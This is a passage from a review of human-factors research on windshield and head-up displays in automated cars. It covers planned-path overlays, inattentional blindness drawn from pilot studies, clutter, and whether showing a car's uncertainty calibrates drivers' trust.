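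Wang and colleagues' drivers were also unusually well prepared. Each had practised with a silent failure, and new events then came about every five minutes. Someone who drives an hour a day and passes an unframed pedestrian every 20 days would see one every 20 hours of driving, or 240 times less often. The drivers also had reason to intervene at the slightest doubt, because the simulator only recorded an error and resumed the drive if they took over when nothing was wrong, and the analysis of performance covers only successful takeovers and how early they came. The experiment therefore tests how well a display helps people who expect the car to fail.

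### Planned paths in other experiments

Continuously showing the car's planned path helped drivers more than an occasional arrow in a simulator experiment in which the car failed only once, about 20 minutes into the drive. The drivers, Toyota employees on a simulated urban expressway, had their hands off the wheel and had been told to keep watching the road. One group had a head-up display with three marks that always showed where in its lane the car would be one, two and three seconds later. The other group saw an arrow only when the car was about to change its path. When the car failed to detect an object ahead, 19 of the 21 drivers with the marks avoided it, compared with 13 of the 23 with the arrow. Drivers with the marks also took hold of the wheel sooner, with 4.0 seconds left before a collision instead of 2.2.

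The U.S. Department of Transportation (2024) misreports these figures in its summary of the experiment. It states that the displays can reduce collisions by 56 to 90 percent, but these are roughly the shares of drivers in each group who avoided the object. Nobody drove without a display, so the experiment can't show how many collisions either display prevented. Ten percent of drivers crashed with the marks and 43 percent with the arrow, which is a large difference but is based on only 12 crashes.

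This is better evidence than Wang and colleagues' experiment in one important respect, because the drivers had not practised with several failures shortly beforehand. It is also evidence about missing marks, because both displays normally showed a yellow triangle when the car detected an object but showed none in the failure. Ten of the 23 drivers with the arrow still crashed. The three marks were on a small diagram of the lane rather than overlaid on the road, so a planned path may be useful without augmented reality. It is unknown whether the advantage would last after months of use.

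A path display may be particularly useful when the car slowly drifts out of its lane. Spiessl, who studied how drivers recognise automation errors, found that they had difficulty with this situation. He responded with a display of the car's predicted path, which drivers could compare with the road. If the software calculates this path from the lane the cameras detect, the display relies on the same data as the automation and can repeat its error. If it uses the steering angle and speed instead, the display shows where the car is heading even when the cameras have misread the lane.

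The difference can be hard to see, however. A car that drifts sideways at half a metre per second while travelling at 120 km/h is heading only

$$\arctan\frac{0.5}{33.3} \approx 0.86^\circ$$

away from the lane. A display that is one degree out of alignment could hide the drift, or make a car that is driving straight seem to drift. Spiessl also found that feedback through the steering wheel helped drivers recognise errors, and that kind of feedback doesn't have to line up with anything.

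Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023), in *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield*, studied failures that come without warning, with the car's planned path shown on the windshield. According to Wang and colleagues, the path improved drivers' takeover responses. *Walking the Line*, a presentation of related work by Jung's group, explains that the group did the research because most earlier takeover studies had assumed that a car at its limits would request a takeover in time.

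*Augmented Reality Head-Up Display: A Visual Support During Malfunctions in Partially Automated Driving?* (Feierle, Schlichtherle and Bengler, 2022) tested 52 people in a simulator of city driving, where they experienced one failure of the car's speed control and one of its steering. Those with an AR-HUD took over sooner and crashed less often than those with the comparison display. Among drivers who avoided a crash, takeover quality did not differ between the displays. Many people crashed with either display, so the researchers concluded that a Level 2 car in a city needs some other protection for when the driver doesn't react.

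Online experiments are much weaker evidence about driving, but they show that people can read a planned path. In *Is my AV crashing?* (2023), 394 people in Australia looked at photographs of traffic with a path drawn on the road and decided whether a driver would need to intervene. They were right 87 percent of the time. Boxes around other road users made no significant difference, but the boxes were the same whether the path was safe or not, so they could not help people tell which it was. The experiment did not test photographs without the path. People made more mistakes when the path was unsafe. They took an average of 4.8 seconds to answer in those cases, including the time to move the cursor, and a car at 50 km/h travels 66 metres in that time.

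A companion experiment, *Shared intention and shared awareness for conditional automated driving* (2024), used videos of 10 to 15 seconds and did include a version with no display. Participants said they found the path useful and felt less stressed with it, but the experiment recorded only their opinions, not whether they would have intervened in time. The number of participants and their average age are the same as in the photo experiment, so the two probably tested the same people and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

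### Warning about what the car cannot classify

Another approach is to give the display information that the main perception system lacks, which is possible if the car can detect something in the road but can't identify it. *ORIAS* (Colley, Askari and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that asks the driver to label an object the car doesn't recognise, or to choose what the car should do about it. Twenty people tried it in a simulator, found it easy to use and mostly gave correct answers. The driver doesn't have to take the wheel, and the car gets more accurate information about the road. But the car has to detect that it needs help, so the system can't deal with a pedestrian the car has missed altogether.

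The gaze guidance that Shleibik and colleagues propose has a similar limit, because the cues start with a takeover request, when the failure is no longer silent. The idea, still untested on people, might also delay the driver too much. Each cue is supposed to change once the driver's eyes have reached it. If the driver needs 0.4 seconds for each of two intermediate cues and the hazard itself, the sequence takes 1.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 17 metres. That could be worthwhile if one of the cues reveals a cyclist beside the car, but a driver who only needs to brake would be better off looking straight at the hazard. Shleibik and colleagues also cite research in which very conspicuous alerts slowed people's reactions, and the pulsing and coloured cues they plan to use might do the same.

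Another vehicle can provide an independent view of the road. *Cooperative Saliency-based Obstacle Detection and AR Rendering for Increased Situational Awareness* (2023) describes a system in which one car detects an obstacle (a pothole in the paper's example) and a following car shows its driver a warning on the windshield. The second driver can receive the warning before their own car's sensors could detect the obstacle. This helps only if a suitably equipped car has recently passed, so it is better suited to potholes and roadworks than to a child who has just run into the street. The demonstration shows that the warning can appear in the right place, but not that drivers respond to it.

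A second detector inside the car would be available all the time, but to help, it has to fail at different moments from the first. Suppose the main system misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the second detector misses one in 10. If their failures are unrelated, both miss one pedestrian in 10,000. But if half of the main system's misses happen in glare that blinds both detectors, both miss about one in 1,800. A different kind of sensor, such as radar or a thermal camera, would probably help more than a second program analysing the same camera images.

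The usual objection to connecting the second detector to the brakes is false alarms. For a driver who passes 50 pedestrians a day, the detector would catch a pedestrian that the main system had missed about once every 22 days. If it also gave one false alarm a day, the car would brake unnecessarily 22 times for each pedestrian it correctly caught, and most of those pedestrians would be on the pavement, out of danger. A faint mark on the windshield does much less harm when it is wrong, so it makes sense to show uncertain detections to the driver instead of braking for them. However, a driver who has seen 22 false marks may not look carefully at the next one.

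## Whether overlays draw attention away from the road

Even a correct mark on the windshield can draw the driver's attention away from the rest of the scene. Researchers first observed this problem in pilots, decades before car displays drew frames around pedestrians.

### Looking without noticing

In the 1970s, the psychologist Ulric Neisser overlaid two films of people passing a ball and asked viewers to press a key each time one particular team made a pass. Viewers could do this easily, but many did not notice a woman with an umbrella who crossed the scene for about four seconds. Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris later filmed both teams with a single camera and sent a woman in a gorilla costume through the game. More than half of the viewers who were counting the white team's passes missed her.

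*Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDs* (de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025) highlights two findings from this research that are relevant to windshield displays. Viewers missed the unexpected visitor more often when the films were see-through and overlapped, much as graphics overlap a road. The visitor's distance from the players being watched also made little difference, although being close should have helped if attention simply covered an area, like a spotlight.

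Attention may instead go to objects. *Implications of Object vs. Space Based Theories of Attention* (Long, 1994) describes a theory in which people first divide a scene into groups of things that share a colour, shape or movement. In this theory, they then take in everything about one group at once, but need extra time to switch to another. A speed reading stays still on the windshield while the road moves past, so the two form separate groups even when the reading is directly in front of the road.

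Shared movement seems especially important. Jarmasz, Herdman and Johannsdottir (2005), in *Object-Based Attention and Cognitive Tunneling*, found that display elements that move together form a group, and that this is enough to hold attention. McCann, Lynch and colleagues (1993) found that people responded more slowly when they needed information from both the display and the outside scene than when they needed only one. The difference shrank when neither the display nor the scene moved.

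Location still matters. Long cites research in which a distracting item within about one degree of a target slowed people's responses, and a 1991 experiment by Kramer and Jacobsen in which location had a larger effect than grouping. Attention probably depends partly on location and partly on grouping. This suggests that a driver can see a frame that moves exactly with a pedestrian as part of the pedestrian, while a text message in the same place competes with the pedestrian for attention. A frame that lags behind in a turn may lose this advantage because it no longer moves with the pedestrian.

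### What pilots missed

Fischer, Haines and Price (1980), in *Cognitive issues in head-up displays*, had eight airline pilots land a simulated Boeing 727 in poor visibility, sometimes with a head-up display and sometimes with ordinary instruments. After many normal landings, another aircraft unexpectedly moved onto the runway. Pilots took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the head-up display and 1.75 seconds without it. At 70 metres per second, a plane travels about 167 metres in the extra time. Two of the eight pilots never saw the other aircraft when using the head-up display, although they were looking towards it. Yet pilots followed the flight path better with the head-up display in every condition, so anyone judging by flying accuracy alone would have recommended it.

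Eight pilots are too few for firm conclusions, and the two displays differed in more than position. The head-up display had a modern, integrated layout, while the instrument panel had dials. Pilots also had to refocus their eyes between the panel and the runway. Long and his adviser, Christopher Wickens, removed both differences by showing 32 pilots the same symbols at the same optical distance, either head-up or head-down. Pilots with the head-up display still responded more slowly to the unexpected event, but they switched faster from the instruments to the outside view when the runway appeared as expected.

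Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, found the same pattern when they combined all the studies they could find that compared equivalent information on head-up and head-down displays. Head-up displays were better for most tasks, and they made pilots worse at detecting events during the final approach only when the events were entirely unexpected.

Later analyses complicate this. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) pooled results from simulator studies of rare events, such as an aircraft on the runway or a warning light. In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) then separated the first such event each pilot encountered from later ones.

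| Event | Missed with a head-up display | Missed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 36% | 27% |
| Inside the cockpit | 46% | 51% |
| The pilot's first rare event | 37% | 48% |
| Later rare events | 40% | 28% |

As expected, pilots missed more events outside the window with the head-up display, but this seemed to be true only of later events, when they already knew that something might happen. They missed the first, surprising event less often with the display, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is nearly the opposite of what Fadden and colleagues found. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the 48 percent may be too high, because several of the studies without a head-up display gave pilots a compelling picture on the instrument panel that drew their eyes down.

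The disagreement matters for cars because an automated system that fails without warning after months of faultless driving presents the driver with a first surprise. The analysis by Fadden and colleagues is better suited to the question because it compared equivalent information, whereas pooling raw counts mixes studies that differed in other ways. Surprise seems to matter more than the display. Pilots missed 50 percent of first events outside the window and 23 percent of later ones, and this 27-point difference is three times the 9 points associated with head-up displays.

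### Runways and tunnels

Some graphics for pilots line up with the world, such as an outline drawn around the real runway. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite aviation research in which these graphics reduced the risk of overlooking something. This fits the idea of groups, because the outline and the runway share a shape and move together.

The same research suggests that another aligned graphic, the tunnel display or "highway in the sky", increased the risk. It shows the planned flight path as a tunnel for the pilot to fly through. It is very good at keeping pilots on course, but it appears in empty air, with no object outside for it to line up with. Pilots also have a reason to keep looking at it, because following it is their main task. A doctoral thesis, *Conformal Flight Path Symbology for Head-Up Displays* (1998), found that pilots with a tunnel spread their attention more widely across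 the view. However, it found little evidence that graphics attached to the air helped pilots attend to the graphics and the distant scene at once. Graphics attached to the ground were more promising.

In the ten studies that Hooey and colleagues pooled, pilots with a tunnel display missed 45 percent of events outside the window, compared with 22 percent without one. All ten studies showed the tunnel on the instrument panel, so the figures are evidence that compelling guidance can hold a pilot's attention, but not that placing it over the outside view makes the problem worse.

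A planned-path ribbon on a windshield lies on the road, like the runway outline, but it marks a future movement, as the tunnel does, instead of a real object. A supervising driver doesn't have to steer along the ribbon, which should make it less absorbing. But it is useful for supervision only if the driver keeps comparing it with the road.

The closest evidence from driving is a simulator experiment by Sharfi and Shinar, described by Gabbard and colleagues, in which graphics highlighted the edges of the lane at night. The graphics made drivers more confident and reduced their workload, but also made them worse at detecting unexpected obstacles. These graphics were aligned with real features of the road, so alignment alone is not enough to make a graphic harmless. The drivers needed the lane edges to steer, though, and someone whose car does the steering has less reason to stare at them.

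### Reading messages on a test road

De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard ran the most realistic of these driving experiments, using a real car on a closed 3.5-kilometre road. The 24 drivers, aged 19 to 44, steered by hand at 56 km/h, 150 metres behind another car. At times they read aloud text messages of one, two or three lines from a head-up display 15 degrees wide, and at other times they had nothing to read. They also had to call out when they saw the brake light of the car ahead, or a child-sized mannequin or small grey square at the roadside.

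Drivers missed 42 of the 576 things they were supposed to report and reported another 18 too late. The researchers list 55 of these 60 cases by message length, which leaves five for the times when drivers had nothing to read. This fits the reported odds well.

| Text on the display | Missed or late, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3.5% |
| One line | 14 | 9.7% |
| Two lines | 19 | 13.2% |
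| Three lines | 22 | 15.3% |

After allowing for the type of object, the researchers found that the odds of detecting an object in time were 3.0 times as high with no text as with one line, 4.5 times as high as with two lines and 5.4 times as high as with three. Odds are successes divided by failures, so these ratios are larger than the change in how often drivers succeeded. Drivers detected about 97 percent of objects in time with no text and about 85 percent with three lines. Late or missed detections, which are what matter for safety, became roughly four times as common.

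Twenty-one of the 24 drivers missed something or responded late at least once. This is about what chance would produce if everyone were equally prone to it. If each driver had a 10.4 percent chance of failing at each of 24 events, the expected number would be

$$24 \times (1 - 0.896^{24}) \approx 22.$$

The problem was therefore not confined to a few careless drivers.

Reading also made drivers slower to report the objects they did detect. On average, they reported objects from 46 metres away with nothing to read and from 35 metres away with two or three lines of text, a difference of 0.7 seconds at 56 km/h. Glare in the videos and interference in the sound recordings meant the researchers could calculate these distances for only 297 events, so the distances are less reliable than the counts.

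### Were drivers really looking at what they missed?

Drivers completely missed 42 events, and eye-tracking glasses recorded where they were looking in 38 of them. In 33 of those 38, the driver's gaze had rested on the object for at least a tenth of a second. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard classify these 33 misses as inattentional blindness. Twenty-nine involved the brake light and four involved the grey square, while drivers never completely missed the child.

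The finding about the brake light is unclear because a driver who was only reading the text could have counted as looking at the light. The text appeared in front of the car ahead. A brake light 40 centimetres wide spans only 0.15 degrees at 150 metres, and the researchers added a margin for error when deciding whether a driver had looked at it. The text also appeared three metres away, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not tell whether drivers were focusing on it or on the road.

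Exposure time could explain part of the difference between the brake light and the roadside objects. The light came on for about two seconds, whereas the mannequin and the square stayed in view until the car passed them. Drivers took an average of 2.4 seconds to read a one-line message and 7.3 seconds to read a three-line message. A driver who finished reading a message before checking the road could miss the light but still have time to spot the mannequin.

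The practical danger is the same either way, because the driver's eyes point at a braking car and the driver doesn't notice it. But the distinction matters for design, because moving the text away from the hazard should help if drivers are only looking at text that happens to be in front of it, but may not if they are looking at the hazard itself and failing to notice it.

The experiment is even less direct as evidence about perception overlays. Its drivers were steering and reading aloud messages that had nothing to do with the road, whereas a frame around a pedestrian marks something on the road and doesn't have to be read. The experiment also didn't test the same messages on a dashboard or a phone, where looking down to read them might well have been worse, so the results show how reading interferes with driving but not whether using a head-up display adds to the problem.

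Other features probably made the test too easy. There was no other traffic, and the drivers knew what to look for. They might have missed far more, as the pilots did, if they hadn't been expecting the brake light. All of them kept the car in its lane throughout, so the problem didn't show in their steering. It would show even less in an assisted car, which keeps to the lane whether or not the driver is paying attention.

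Most drivers said they were "often" aware of the car ahead when its brake light came on. That was about right, because the reported percentages imply that they detected 157 of the 192 brake lights in time, or 82 percent. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard think that drivers overestimated their awareness, because only 8 percent chose "rarely".

### Marked hazards and the ones beside them

Graphics that mark the hazard itself produce much better results. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite two recent studies in which boxes around pedestrians or a braking car made drivers less likely to overlook them. This would be expected if drivers perceive the box and the pedestrian as a single group, although a bright box would attract attention even without that grouping.

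In a 2013 simulator study by Rusch and others, boxes around potential roadside hazards did not make drivers worse at noticing other objects. The 27 participants drove on straight rural roads while a box closed in around each potential hazard. The boxes made them more likely to respond to pedestrians and warning signs, but not to vehicles. Occasional false or missing boxes did no measurable harm. Schall and others also found no interference among 20 drivers aged 65 to 85.

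In a 1999 experiment outside driving, Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and Jacob Seagull had people search a landscape for hidden targets while wearing a see-through helmet display. Cues helped people find the targets they expected but made them more likely to miss an unexpected target that had no cue. The increase in misses was smaller when the cue was attached to the landscape than when it was fixed to the screen, and smaller still when people used a hand-held display, which moved the cue out of their line of sight.

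The studies' different settings could explain their disagreement. A straight rural road has few things to look at, so a driver has time to notice a box and then look around. Someone searching a cluttered landscape has less attention to spare. Supervising a car on a quiet motorway is more like driving on the rural road, while supervising one on a busy shopping street is more like searching the landscape. The distraction argument would then be strongest in towns, where pedestrians also most need the driver to notice them.

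The cues that help people most when correct may also be the ones they follow most blindly when wrong. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern when 56 people searched a room for one of 48 objects, some with the help of a head-worn augmented reality display.

A frame around one person can also hide the car's failure to detect another. Suppose a display draws a frame one metre wide around a pedestrian 20 metres away. At 60 metres, the same frame covers a strip three metres wide. If the car has missed a child in that strip, the child appears inside the pedestrian's frame, and it looks as if the car has detected both people. The driver can no longer tell that the child has no frame, which is the only clue the overlay could have given that the car missed the child.

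Better detection does not always make driving safer. Gabbard and colleagues describe a simulator study by Fu and others in which an augmented reality collision warning improved driving performance but also encouraged riskier driving, especially among young people.

### Clutter, covering and position

Text on the windshield can cover a hazard completely. At a distance of 50 metres, a message four degrees wide and one degree high covers an area 3.5 metres wide and 0.87 metres high, enough to cover most of a child 1.2 metres tall. The graphics are partly transparent, so the child would not disappear, but the contrast would fall, especially at dusk.

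An outline covers much less of the view, but the covered area grows with each one added. *Augmented Reality for Vehicle-Driver Communication* warns that an interface that marks every vehicle and pedestrian may start to hide things as traffic increases, and it calls for research into when added information becomes harmful. Nobody has established such a limit for supervising drivers. All but two of the articles in that review tested displays in clear weather, so most of the evidence comes from scenes that drivers could see well without help.

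*Cognitive Tunneling in Head-Up Display (HUD) Superimposed Symbology* (Foyle, Dowell and Hooey, 2001) measured the effect of position more precisely. Thirty-two people flew a simulated aircraft along a winding trail of markers on the ground while trying to stay at 100 feet. Their altitude appeared as a small number, either directly over the trail or 7.7 or 15.4 degrees away from it. The number helped them hold their altitude almost equally well in every position, but it made them worse at following the trail only when it was directly over the trail.

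This is surprising, because people had to move their eyes to read the more distant numbers. Foyle and colleagues suggest that the eye movement may help by making people aware that they have stopped watching the trail. When the number is over the trail, they may not realise that their attention has moved.

A distance of about eight degrees is hard to achieve on a current AR-HUD, because the corners of a display measuring 10 by 5 degrees are only 5.6 degrees from its centre. Information that isn't tied to anything on the road would have to go outside that area, for example on a strip at the base of the windshield or high on the dashboard. However, the eight-degree figure comes from glances at a three-digit number in a desktop simulator, and longer text would keep drivers' eyes away from the road for longer.

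Driving studies have found both benefits and risks in placing graphics near the middle of the windshield. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard describe a study by Smith and others in which drivers were more likely to hit a suddenly braking car when the display was in the middle. Other studies they cite found that drivers steered better with graphics near the middle. In an assisted car, the automation steers, so the driver would gain little from the central position and still face the higher risk of hitting a braking car.

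### What to show, and for how long

The on-road results support showing no text on the windshield more strongly than they support shortening messages. The clearest difference was between no text and any text, while the differences between one, two and three lines were not statistically significant. The experimenters replaced each message with a new one as soon as the driver had read it. Drivers read an average of about four one-line messages or two three-line messages per trial, so even short messages kept them reading. Splitting a long message into short ones may therefore achieve little if the driver reads them one after another.

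At Level 2, a designer should keep personal messages off the windshield while the car is moving. At Level 3, the driver may read, and the windshield is a reasonable place for messages until the car requests a takeover. Any message should then disappear at once, because a driver who finished reading three lines before taking over would use up an entire seven-second time budget.

Graphics about the road should be attached to the thing they describe. If the software can't align them well, a plain symbol away from the centre of the view is probably safer than a frame that drifts across the scene. To mark a pedestrian, an outline or a shadow on the road is better than solid colour, which covers the person.

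Deciding how many road users to mark is harder. Marking only urgent hazards keeps the view clear, and the evidence on clutter favours it. But most pedestrians then have no frame, so a driver can no longer take a missing frame as a sign that the car may not have detected someone. Marking everyone preserves that clue but crowds the view on the streets where the driver would need it. Designers who choose to mark few people should tell drivers that the display is a warning system and that they must look for everyone else unaided.

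It is also unclear when a frame should disappear, and none of these experiments tested this directly. Zheng and colleagues' display already uses a prediction of the driver's attention to decide which hazards to mark, and a display could similarly remove a frame once the driver has looked at the hazard. But if drivers can look at a brake light without noticing it, a glance is poor evidence that they have seen the hazard. A frame around someone in the car's path should stay until the danger has passed or the driver has started to respond.

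## Whether showing perception and uncertainty leads drivers to trust the car correctly

In a study by Wang and colleagues, drivers trusted the car more when the windshield showed its planned path, even though the car failed six times. Whether that was an improvement depends on how much they should have trusted it. Supervising drivers who trust the car too much stop checking it, and those who trust it too little brake unnecessarily or switch the automation off. A display that raised everyone's trust by the same amount would help drivers who trust the car too little but endanger those who already trust it too much.

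### More trust and better-calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when a driver relies on the car as much as its reliability in that situation warrants. *Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, describes appropriate trust with three terms from John Lee and Katrina See. Calibration is how well trust matches what the car can do. Resolution is how much trust changes when the car's ability changes, for example when it drives into fog. Specificity is how well the driver distinguishes between parts of the system, such as steering and braking.

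Suppose a car copes with 95 percent of difficult situations in clear weather and 75 percent in fog. A driver who trusts it 85 percent in both is right on average, but won't watch more closely in fog. Another driver trusts it 80 percent in clear weather and 60 percent in fog, which is 15 points too low in both. This driver is probably the safer supervisor, because their trust drops by the right amount in fog. An experiment that reported only average trust would make the first driver look better.

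The simplest way to measure trust is to ask drivers about it. Kunze and colleagues had people rate, as a percentage, how much they currently trusted the system to drive safely. A single question like this is quick enough to repeat during the drive as conditions change. But researchers cannot compare an answer of "70 percent" with a failure rate such as one failure per 10,000 kilometres, so these ratings can show whether trust rises and falls when it should, but hardly whether it is at the right level.

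Researchers can also infer trust from where drivers look. If a driver makes $n$ glances at the road or the instruments in a period $T$, and glance $i$ lasts $t_i$, the two usual measures are

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{n}{T}, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i.$$

Ten glances of 1.2 seconds each in 40 seconds give a glance frequency of 0.25 per second and a ratio of 30 percent of the time spent glancing. Kunze and colleagues found that people who glanced more often trusted the car less, by about 3 points for each extra glance every ten seconds. Gaze is harder to fake than a rating, but de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard found that drivers can look at a brake light without noticing it. Kunze and colleagues counted glances at their uncertainty display as monitoring, so the display raised the frequency partly by giving people something else to look at.

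The most direct test is whether drivers intervene when, and only when, they need to. Experimenters have to record both missed failures and unnecessary interventions, because a driver can avoid the first by braking for everything and the second by never braking.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, combine the two errors in one score. They asked 315 people how much they would gain or lose from each decision, such as braking when the car advises it. If the car's advice is right with probability $p$, a decision is worth

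$$V = pG + (1-p)\bar{G},$$

where $G$ is its value if the advice is right and $\bar{G}$ its value if the advice is wrong. The score compares the driver's decision with the one that has the highest $V$. For example, let braking be worth 10 points for a real obstacle and −2 for an imaginary one, and driving on −10 and 1. If the advice to brake is right 80 percent of the time, braking is worth 7.6 points and driving on −7.8. Driving on becomes the better choice only when the advice is right less than 13 percent of the time. With stakes like these, a driver can sensibly follow advice that is usually wrong.

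In two simulator experiments with 54 people each, drivers came close to the best decision when they had more than 3.5 seconds to decide. With less time, they tended to make the cautious choice whatever the car suggested. Drivers heard the suggestions aloud and were told the car's accuracy in advance, so their task was easier than reading reliability off a windshield. The results still suggest that a display has to influence trust well before an emergency, because drivers may no longer weigh the car's reliability in the last three seconds.

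### Why one display raised trust and another lowered it

Two experiments from 2013 seem to contradict each other on whether showing the car's uncertainty raises or lowers drivers' trust. Tove Helldin and others showed uncertainty as seven bars on the instrument panel. Drivers with the bars took over sooner than those without, although they had spent longer on other activities, and they trusted the car less. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed a symbol of an uncertain face on the instrument panel in unclear situations. Drivers with the symbol had a longer time to collision when the automation failed, had better situation awareness, and trusted the car more.

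Both displays seem to have made drivers safer, so whether trust rose or fell was a poor guide to their value. A display that calibrates trust should lower it in drivers who expect too much of the car and raise it in those who expect too little. Both results could be improvements if Helldin's drivers initially overestimated the car and Beller's underestimated it, but the average trust in each study doesn't show whether they did.

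The designs also differed in when they showed uncertainty. Bars that are always visible keep reminding the driver that the car can make mistakes. A face that appears only in unclear situations implies that the car is confident the rest of the time, which may be reassuring. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation: bars lower trust because they don't show what the car is uncertain about. It cites an experiment by Peintner and others (2022) in which both bars and percentages reduced trust.

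The results may also depend on which questions people answer. The drivers in Beller and colleagues' study knew more about the car's fallibility but still rated it higher. That makes sense if they were rating the car and its warnings together, since a car that signals its uncertainty is more useful than one that doesn't. A driver could trust that combination more and still trust the car less whenever the face appears, as a supervising driver should.

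### A heartbeat that rises in fog

Kunze and colleagues ran a more detailed test with 34 people, who searched for targets on a tablet while a simulated Level 3 car drove for 20 minutes on a motorway at 70 mph. The fog varied in four steps, with visibility from about 1,000 metres down to 91. One group had a stylised heart on the instrument panel that beat 50 times a minute in clear air and 140 times in the thickest fog. The panel flashed red for half a second whenever the rate rose. The car failed once, in thick fog, and requested a takeover seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

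Both groups could have seen the fog by looking up, but only the group with the heartbeat trusted the car less as visibility fell. The share of time they spent looking at the road was 22 percentage points higher in the 40 seconds of thick fog before the request than in the 40 seconds of clear air before that. The other group's gaze did not change significantly. People with the heartbeat also answered more questions correctly when the researchers froze the simulation.

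After the request, the shortest time to collision averaged 2.77 seconds with the heartbeat and 1.64 without it. A car still travelling at 70 mph would cover 35 metres in the extra 1.13 seconds. Drivers with the heartbeat also swerved less sharply, but they first touched the controls only 0.27 seconds sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant. The display therefore seems to have helped by getting drivers to look at the road before the request, not by making them react faster.

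This is good evidence that drivers can adjust their trust from moment to moment, but it doesn't show that they adjusted it to the car's reliability. The displayed heart rate matched visibility exactly, so drivers never saw a calm heartbeat before a failure that had nothing to do with fog. The experiment included only one failure, so it also couldn't establish how much less reliable the car was in fog. Drivers' trust followed the display, and might have followed a misleading one just as closely. The red flash may also have contributed to the result, and a chime meaning "look up" might have been enough.

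With the heartbeat display, people spent 12 percent of the time before the takeover request looking at it, reported more effort, and completed fewer searches even in clear air. A Level 3 driver can look at the display instead of the tablet for much of that time, but a Level 2 driver would have to look away from the road. Kunze's doctoral thesis reports a simulator comparison in which a display that drivers could follow with peripheral vision needed less monitoring and kept the benefits for trust and driving. Shi and colleagues' light strips were similarly effective for takeover requests, so the edge of the driver's view may suit a general warning better than the windshield does.

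### Uncertainty attached to the road

A general warning doesn't show drivers whether to worry about the steering or the speed. In *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018) wanted to show the two separately, with graphics along the lane for steering and bars across it for speed. They describe a theory that people merge their trust in several aids into one judgement, so an unreliable lane-keeping system could make drivers distrust reliable automatic braking. Separate graphics might prevent this, but extra detail about individual functions adds to workload, according to Kunze's thesis.

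The 2018 experiment tested only how to draw the graphics. Forty-six people at a desktop screen sorted three versions of each graphic, which differed in one of 11 properties, such as colour, size or flashing rate. On a consistency scale with a maximum of 1, hue scored 0.96 for steering and 0.99 for speed, while position scored only 0.57 for steering.

However, Kunze and colleagues asked people to sort the graphics by urgency, because participants in a pilot test struggled with the ideas of uncertainty and reliability. The result shows that people agree on which colour looks more urgent, but they may not understand that the colour means the car is unsure.

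If the frame around a detected object fades as the car's confidence drops, drivers could mistake low certainty for low urgency, which could be dangerous. On a map, blurring means that readers should put less weight on the data, but a driver should look harder at whatever the car is uncertain about. A faint frame around a pedestrian may suggest that this person matters less than the others, when the driver most needs to check that person. A colour that becomes more striking as confidence falls would avoid this problem, but it would also draw the driver's eyes to the car's least reliable detections, many of which will be shadows and signs.

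Showing a car's uncertainty on the windshield doesn't ensure that drivers use it to watch the road. In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) let 215 people watch entertaining videos in a realistic simulator of a Level 3 car. Some had a head-up display of the car's uncertainty, some had their viewing interrupted from time to time, some had both, and some had neither. The display alone had negative effects compared with neither. It appeared to distract drivers, according to *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head Up Display Designs* (2026), a summary by Seeing Machines, which supplies driver monitoring and had a co-author on the study. Interruptions led drivers to divide their attention between the video and the road, and worked better with the display than without it.

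The experiment measured where people looked, so it can't show who would have taken over safely. But it is far larger than Kunze and colleagues' heartbeat study, and it suggests that the heartbeat display worked because it also interrupted people, with a red flash each time the uncertainty increased. A display of uncertainty may need a prompt like this, since a driver absorbed in something else has no reason to notice a gradual change.

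### Showing what the car sees

Coloured segmentation shows uncertainty indirectly, because the driver can see where the colours spill over an edge or flicker. Mark Colley and others tried this in 2021 because an abstract symbol can hide the source of the uncertainty. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* reports that the colours improved situation awareness but did not change trust or mental load. Trust may have stayed the same because people learned nothing about the car's reliability, or because they trusted it less in scenes where the colours were wrong and more where they were right. To find out, researchers would have to compare trust ratings for each scene with a record of the software's mistakes.

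Even the gain in awareness is uncertain, since Brandt and colleagues found no such effect among 114 remote assistants. In *Little Road Driving HUD*, Currano, Park and colleagues (2021) showed 298 people online two driving scenes with one of three versions of an augmented reality display. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people were less aware of the situation with a display than without one. They were also less aware in more complex scenes. Some later papers, including *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments*, cite this experiment as showing an improvement, but its abstract reports a decline.

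The effect also depended on driving style, together with the complexity of the scene and the display. The researchers tried several definitions of complexity, such as the number of objects in the scene and the number of lit pixels. They concluded that the link with driving style needs further study, so a carmaker couldn't yet use it to decide which drivers to show less information.

Drivers' ability to check a display probably matters more than how much it shows. Jansen and colleagues cite work by Woide and others (2022) in which a display of detected vehicles built trust only when people could compare it with the real traffic, and marks for vehicles that weren't there undermined that trust. This is encouraging for supervision because it means people lower their trust when they see a mistake. But a missing mark, such as no frame around a pedestrian, is much harder to notice than a false one.

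### Displays tuned to each driver

If people differ, software could adjust the display to each of them. The 2026 study tested this with 74 people, who watched simulated rides online over three days. The display had 16 settings, such as whether to colour detected objects and how transparent to make the planned path. In the automatic versions, participants watched a 33-second ride, rated the display, and repeated this 10 or 15 times on the first day. The software used the ratings to estimate how people's opinions depended on the settings, and chose the next design to try based on that estimate. On the second and third days, the software kept adjusting the display for some participants and left it unchanged for others.

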